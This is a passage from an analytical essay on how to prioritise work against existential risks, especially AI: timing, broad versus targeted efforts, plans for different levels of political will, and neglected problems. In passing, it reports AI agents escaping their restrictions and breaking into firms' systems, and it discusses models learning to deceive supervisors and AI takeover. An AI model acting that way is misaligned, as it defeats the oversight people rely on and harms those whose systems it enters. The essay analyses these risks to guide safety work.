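| 10 | 35% | 1.9 points | 25 points |
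| 20 | 12% | 0.7 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0001 points | 0.6 points |

Five such risks together would leave more than half of the future's value, so it isn't absurd to think the world faces AI, engineered pandemics and a few other dangers of this size.

Readers of Shah's summary of the interview raised a more basic objection. One imagined ten Death Stars, the planet-destroying weapons from *Star Wars*, each of which would remove 90% of the Earth's remaining expected value. The value would fall from 100 to 10, then 1, then 0.1, and so on. This situation would be terrible, but it is arithmetically possible, so Christiano's argument needs a separate reason to think that the future is worth a lot in expectation.

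Another commenter compared the situation to a product that fails if any one part fails. Suppose that AI, pandemics and nuclear war would each certainly destroy the future if nobody worked on them. Solving only one or two would then achieve nothing, so work on each looks worthless on its own, even though solving all three would save the future. The commenter concluded that different groups should each deal with the risk they understand best, and that abandoning them all for more immediate problems would be a mistake.

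The table supports this reply. With 20 risks, halving one gains 0.7 points, while halving all of them gains 24, well over 20 times as much. But the conclusion depends on the other groups reducing their risks too. If society is so incompetent that it will neglect the other 19 risks, someone who works on the twentieth will achieve little. General pessimism about institutions can therefore lower the value of work on any particular risk, even though pessimism about only that risk can raise it.

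The claim that there are few large risks works better as advice than as a forecast. Suppose a person thinks the world is equally likely to face one 10% risk or 100 of them. Nearly all the expected gain from halving one risk comes from the case where it is the only one, because with 100 a catastrophe is almost certain anyway. It therefore makes sense to plan for a single risk, even though that case is no more likely to be true.

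### Investing where society is least competent

In his 2014 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser concluded that society should put more effort into problems it is bad at solving, just as a person 5 feet 3 inches tall who wants to play professional basketball has to practise far more than a tall person. If civilisation is good at making smartphones but bad at controlling dangerous technology, it should start earlier and spend more on the latter. He acknowledged that other work might be more urgent if civilisation were going to handle advanced AI as well as it handled CFCs.

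The inference holds when there is no alternative. A very short person who must become a professional player should practise more, but one who can choose another career probably should, because even a lot of practice is unlikely to be enough. Humanity cannot choose another planet, so it has to get through every serious risk. But a donor or researcher can choose which risk to work on, and more effort where society is weak is useful only if it can change the outcome.

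Suppose society has a 98% chance of handling one danger by default, a 50% chance of handling a second and a 1% chance of handling a third. Suppose also that failure would do the same harm in each case, and that a project raises the log-odds of success by 0.1. The project then raises the chance of success by about 0.2, 2.5 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively. Muehlhauser's inference holds for the first two dangers but not for the third.

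The value of extra work also depends on why institutions do badly. If nobody has a reason to pay for the work, R will be small and a donor can pay for it directly. But a donor who pays for more advice may achieve nothing if officials already ignore good advice. That seems to be the problem in Muehlhauser's example of organ donation, since everyone at his meeting already knew the remedy. Another study of opt-out registers would have been a waste of money, though a campaign to change the officials' incentives might have been worthwhile.

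Sometimes the inference holds for the steps of a response as well as for whole problems. With chances of 0.9 that people see a danger in time, 0.7 that they then act and 0.5 that their action is enough, raising the last chance by 0.1 adds 0.063 to the chance of success, while raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.035. The weakest step is therefore the best place to work if the steps are equally easy to improve. If the last chance is only 0.05, raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.0035, so warning people earlier is worth little until somebody has a remedy that works.

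Muehlhauser addressed his advice to society, but a society that could recognise its weaknesses and spend money on fixing them would already be fairly competent. In practice, the advice is more useful to donors, researchers and officials who can act before the rest of society agrees.

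## Choosing which problems and which futures to prepare for

Donors, researchers and officials who can act before the rest of society agrees still have to decide when to start. If they start before anyone knows what the danger will look like, they may prepare for the wrong one, but they may run out of time if they wait until it is obvious.

### Early work and late work

Ord examined this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The main reason he gave for delaying work was nearsightedness, his term for how poorly people see distant dangers, which makes early work more likely to be wasted. Someone might spend ten years making AI safer and then learn that a different risk mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

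Ord also gave several reasons to start early. A group heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort the sooner somebody notices. Skills and reputations last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Money and supporters can grow, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have what he called serial depth, which means their steps have to happen in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

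He concluded that people should mostly recruit, train and work out priorities at first, and leave most research on particular risks until later. His rough guess was that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while recruiting or setting priorities early could be worth ten times as much as doing so later. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a danger was real or made the subject respectable. Readers added that a movement needs real research to attract researchers, and that people who attempt a problem learn things they can't learn by planning.

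This advice depends on how much time is left. In 2014 Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour spent building it early leads to a hundred hours of work after about 25 years, but only two and a half after five. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. Anyone who believes that date should, by Ord's reasoning, put far more effort into direct research now than he recommended in 2014.

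### Saving resources until the problem is clear

Hanson would postpone more of the work than Ord would, and save the money for later. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. According to Shah, though, he thought in 2019 that perhaps a hundred people should already be paying attention to the problem.

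Hanson expects AI to develop like most earlier technologies, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army could do more damage, but Hanson compares that risk to the risk of a coup, which societies already know how to guard against. He sees no reason to fear an AI in that position much more than a group of generals.

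Hanson makes an exception for a sudden local explosion in capability, which he and Yudkowsky call "foom". *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) describes a small team that finds a way to greatly improve its AI, which then helps the team find more improvements. Within hours to months, the AI is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Courts and rivals could no longer restrain it, so safety would depend on how the team had designed it at the start. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, because small breakthroughs across a field as wide as AI usually add up to fairly smooth progress.

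*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replies that the warning signs that justify work may already have appeared, and that Christiano considers the work urgent though he doesn't think foom very likely. This reply is stronger now than when Hanson made his case. He complained in 2019 that researchers had no concrete design to work with, and wrote in 2022 that no AI system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. Since the break-ins of 2026, researchers have been able to study real agents that escaped their restrictions. This removes much of the reason for waiting, even if progress stays gradual.

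Hanson also thinks that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources and much less on time. Christiano's view of research only partly supports this. He thinks clean problems about algorithms usually get solved within ten years, unless somebody proves them impossible. Shah doubts that AI safety is such a problem, because nobody can state it without relying on vague ideas such as "trying to do something". If the research takes ten years and the clear warning comes two years before the danger, a large budget at the end may not be enough.

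### A sudden future and a slow one

Someone deciding whether to work on a risk now doesn't know how many others will eventually join. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.3 chance that the danger arrives suddenly, when only 100 people have worked on it, and a 0.7 chance that it arrives slowly, after 10,000 have. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more worker is proportional to 1 divided by the number of workers. Weighted by the chance of each future, it is:

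Sudden: 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.003

Slow: 0.7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00007

The extra worker is worth about 43 times as much in the sudden future, although that future is less likely.

One of Ord's readers made a similar argument for starting AI safety research soon. Another reader replied that early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for later workers, so doing a larger share of the work gives them no advantage. This is correct if the later workers are certain to come. In the sudden future, most of them never get the chance to contribute, so the easy problems stay unsolved unless somebody works on them now.

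The figure of 43 is based on the assumption that success is equally feasible in both futures. If the extra worker instead raises the log-odds of success in inverse proportion to the number of workers, the gain also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success beforehand. The next table shows how this changes the comparison.

| Chance of success if sudden | Chance of success if slow | Value in sudden future ÷ value in slow future |
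|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The row with 190 uses Shah's 70% chance of doom after a sudden jump and an illustrative 5% risk if progress is gradual. With these numbers, a sudden jump deserves even more attention, because gradual progress will probably turn out fine anyway. But someone who thinks a sudden jump would leave almost no hope should prepare for gradual progress instead.

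Work also has to be useful in the future it is meant for. Shah put little trust in his 70% because he was "really confused" about what a world with a sudden jump would look like. A researcher who is equally confused may choose the wrong project. If success is equally feasible in both futures but early work is less than 1/43 as effective in the sudden one, the advantage of preparing for the sudden one disappears.

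The same example shows how much Hanson's advice depends on sudden progress being unlikely. A donor could hire one worker now, or invest the money at 5% a year and hire 2.65 workers in 20 years, but only if the future is slow. With equal feasibility, saving is better only if the chance of a sudden future is below about 1.6%. If nearsightedness makes early research a tenth as useful, as Ord guessed it might, saving is better up to a chance of about 20%. Hanson's conclusion follows if he is right that foom is very unlikely, but someone who gives it a 30% chance should spend the money now.

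### Better institutions or one risk at a time

A donor who doesn't know which danger will come first could try to make society better at handling all of them. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked whether it is better to improve humanity's general ability to meet challenges (the broad approach) or to work on the particular challenges it will face (the targeted approach).

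EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the two types partly by how many steps lie between an action and its benefit, and partly by how many separate paths lead to that benefit. A telescope that searches for asteroids can help prevent an impact in a few steps, all on one path. Better schools might produce wiser voters, more capable officials and better scientists, any of whom might help with several dangers, but each path takes many steps.

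The usual argument for broad work is that it seems to have done better in the past. Someone in 1800 who wanted to protect people in 2000 could not have planned for nuclear weapons, but could have supported education and science. According to the EA Forum article, several writers made this point independently at about the same time, and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made it decades earlier, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as examples. Broad improvements may also help against dangers nobody has thought of.

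A reform that reduces several risks at once doesn't need to reduce any one of them by much to be useful. In the earlier example of five independent 10% risks, halving one risk raises the chance of avoiding all five from 59% to 62.3%. A reform that reduces each risk by a tenth, to 9%, raises it to 62.4%.

But the historical comparison is unfair to targeted work, because until recently hardly anybody had tried to prevent a specific global catastrophe. Since then, people have eradicated smallpox and found nearly all the largest nearby asteroids. Governments also spend so much on schools, universities and administration that a donor adds proportionally very little. And a society that gets better at everything may build dangerous technology sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) describes targeted changes as very important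 in a narrow range of scenarios. So they are a better choice for someone with good reason to think one of those scenarios is likely.

The choice also depends on whether anyone knows how to improve institutions, and the evidence is encouraging only for small improvements. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, volunteers with less than an hour of training forecast 6–11% more accurately than untrained volunteers. In Brazil, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

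But good evidence often isn't enough to get a change adopted. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 experiments in which 30 American cities had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the changes after only 27% of the experiments, and stronger results did not make adoption much more likely. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change if it altered a message they already sent, perhaps because somebody was already responsible for sending it.

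These studies concern letters and forecasts, and nobody has shown that similar methods help a government prevent a catastrophe. Better information would also do little where the problem is incentives. Still, the American results suggest a compromise between the two approaches, giving an existing agency clear responsibility for a neglected danger. Looking back at the 2008 financial crisis, Sinick suspected that officials had left some risks alone because no agency was responsible for them.

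### How much political will to plan for

Someone who has chosen to work on AI must also decide how much help to expect from governments and companies. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, set out plans for reducing AI risk under different levels of political will, from Plan A, which needs the most, to Plan D, which needs the least.

*AI 2040* sets out a detailed Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal between all the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

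Countries would need to check that their rivals were keeping to the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, gives reasons to think they could. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Developers would pause in the mid-2030s, on reaching AI that outperforms top human experts.

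The plan's supporters give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The voluntary American accord of 2026 falls far short of such a deal, since it has no means of enforcement even within the United States.

Plan C relies much more on a responsible leading company. It needs less political will than Plan B but more than Plan D. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough research notes on what such a company should focus on and how its decisions should change if events take a different course.

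It can be worth preparing most for futures with little will to reduce risk, even if each precaution achieves less in them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an international deal and a 60% chance that only a few people inside a company care about safety. Research that lowers the risk by 5 percentage points if there is a deal lowers it by 0.5 points on average. Cheap safeguards that those few people could install might lower the risk by only 2 points in their scenario, but that is 1.2 points on average.

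Political will can also change. If the risk is 50% without a deal and 15% with one, raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points. A campaign that raised the chance by four points would do more good than the cheap safeguards, even though a deal would probably still not happen.

Another approach is to look for measures that would help in any of several futures, so that policymakers don't have to guess which one will occur. *AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, identifies twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its AI scenarios, which include an arms race between the United States and China, international cooperation, and a market dominated by a few large companies. But a measure that suits all five may be too mild for the worst of them, because the drastic steps needed in a dangerous arms race would be wasteful in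 a calmer world.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that even very little political will might be enough to avoid an AI takeover. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put humanity's chance of avoiding one at more than 10% even if the groups working on the problem gained no more people or influence and made no surprising discoveries. The estimate doesn't cover other dangers.

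Karnofsky's hopeful story starts with AI systems that are about as capable as people. Making such systems safe might be easy. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to report dangerous behaviour in other systems, and try to provoke bad behaviour so they could train it away. They would have ordinary reasons to do this, such as fear of lawsuits. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

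More advanced and less safe systems would still follow, but by then AI could do much of the safety research itself. That research would not need to keep pace with the technology forever. It might be enough to find one cheap and widely usable solution, to demonstrate the danger in a way that convinced governments to impose strict rules, or to build security software that could contain even very capable systems.

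Karnofsky admits that the picture is vague and that others may find it unrealistic. AI might become far more powerful than its supervisors before they have safe systems to help them. It might be very hard to build human-level AI without giving it dangerous ambitions, or a few dangerous systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones outnumber them. He thinks each of these objections is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22%, so someone could doubt each objection and still expect failure.

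One condition in Karnofsky's favour has also weakened. In 2023 developers trained models mostly to predict text, with only a little training that rewarded results. Karnofsky thought this made models less likely to learn to deceive their supervisors, and guessed that the situation would get worse. Developers have since made much heavier use of training that rewards results on long tasks.

He did not want his estimate to make anyone relax. If humanity could succeed through luck despite poor preparation, and could fail despite good preparation, then modest improvements can change the outcome. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, he recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies that succeed commercially, and information security. He doesn't think people need a more complete plan for now. Many people who worry about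 AI think it's harmful to help any AI company succeed, even a careful one.

### Planning only for convenient futures

Planning for a lucky future can become wishful thinking. In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky warned against assuming something comfortable but improbable because a plan depends on it. People who do this once tend to do it again. If a plan needs three independent lucky breaks and each has a 20% chance, there is less than a 1% chance that the plan will apply. Yudkowsky advised people to keep facing the situation as it is, so that they would be ready to use good luck nobody could have predicted.

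*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies with an example from the card game Magic. A losing player looks for an "out", a draw that could still win the game, and plays to take advantage of it if it comes, without pretending that it's likely. But the essay concedes that this thinking can also tempt people to plan around comforting but unlikely possibilities.

Probabilities separate good bets from wishful thinking. In the earlier example, the 100 workers had reason to prepare for a sudden future because the benefit, multiplied by the 0.3 chance of that future, was still large enough to matter. That future was also less comfortable than the slow one. A researcher who studies only what would work if every government cooperated, without asking how likely that is, makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

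A plan can be fragile even if each of its assumptions seems likely. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's 2025 safety plan depends on. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. The essay argues for plans that need only one of several conditions to hold. Part of Google's plan works this way, since it can go ahead if either developers can align an early AI that helps with later ones or misalignment is easy to spot.

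### When a field attracts more people

Where extra work helps most can change as institutions and researchers start to deal with a danger. Muehlhauser counted fewer than five full-time researchers on Friendly AI in 2014. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on AI governance and other non-technical work. He counted a wider range of work than Muehlhauser did, but the field has clearly grown a lot.

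Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that losing control of AI is only one of many problems that rapid progress would bring. Leaders might use AI to seize power, countries might race to claim resources in space, and people might create digital beings whose welfare matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill accepted that people could leave some of these problems to more advanced AI, but not those that require decisions before it arrives. In a separate essay that year, MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement to put more effort into such neglected problems. Axios reports that the 2026 case for Plan A covers concentrated power and mass unemployment as well as loss of control.

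With logarithmic returns, one more person would do 22 times as much in a field of 50 people as in AI safety, with 1,100, if the two problems were equally important and tractable. But present staffing can mislead. If the smaller field would grow to 550 people anyway and AI safety only to 2,200, the advantage would fall to 4 times. For example, politicians and voters may have strong ordinary motives to resist mass unemployment once it begins. Digital beings would have no votes and no money, so fewer people would have a selfish reason to protect them, and extra work on their behalf is less likely to duplicate what others will do.

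The main counterargument is that 1,100 people may still be far too few for the problem. If losing control of AI is 22 times as important as a neglected problem, or 22 times as tractable, the advantage of the smaller field disappears even before that field grows. Some people also argue that safety has to come first, because progress on other problems would be worthless if AI took over. That alone is a weak reason to stay, because if there is a 20% chance of a takeover, success on another problem still matters in the other 80% of cases.

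Some work within AI safety is also still neglected. Karnofsky noted in his playbook that people worried about existential risk put little emphasis on information security or on standards and monitoring. Companies now have stronger reasons to pay for some of this, since an AI agent that breaks into another firm's systems brings lawsuits and angry customers. They have less reason to look for a model that behaves well today and would become dangerous only once it was much more capable. Researchers can therefore switch to problems that institutions neglect without leaving the field.

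Some people also lose more than others by moving to a different problem. An experienced alignment researcher who switched to space governance would lose the benefit of years of specialised knowledge, and newcomers to AI safety would lose a teacher. A student who has not yet specialised would lose very little.
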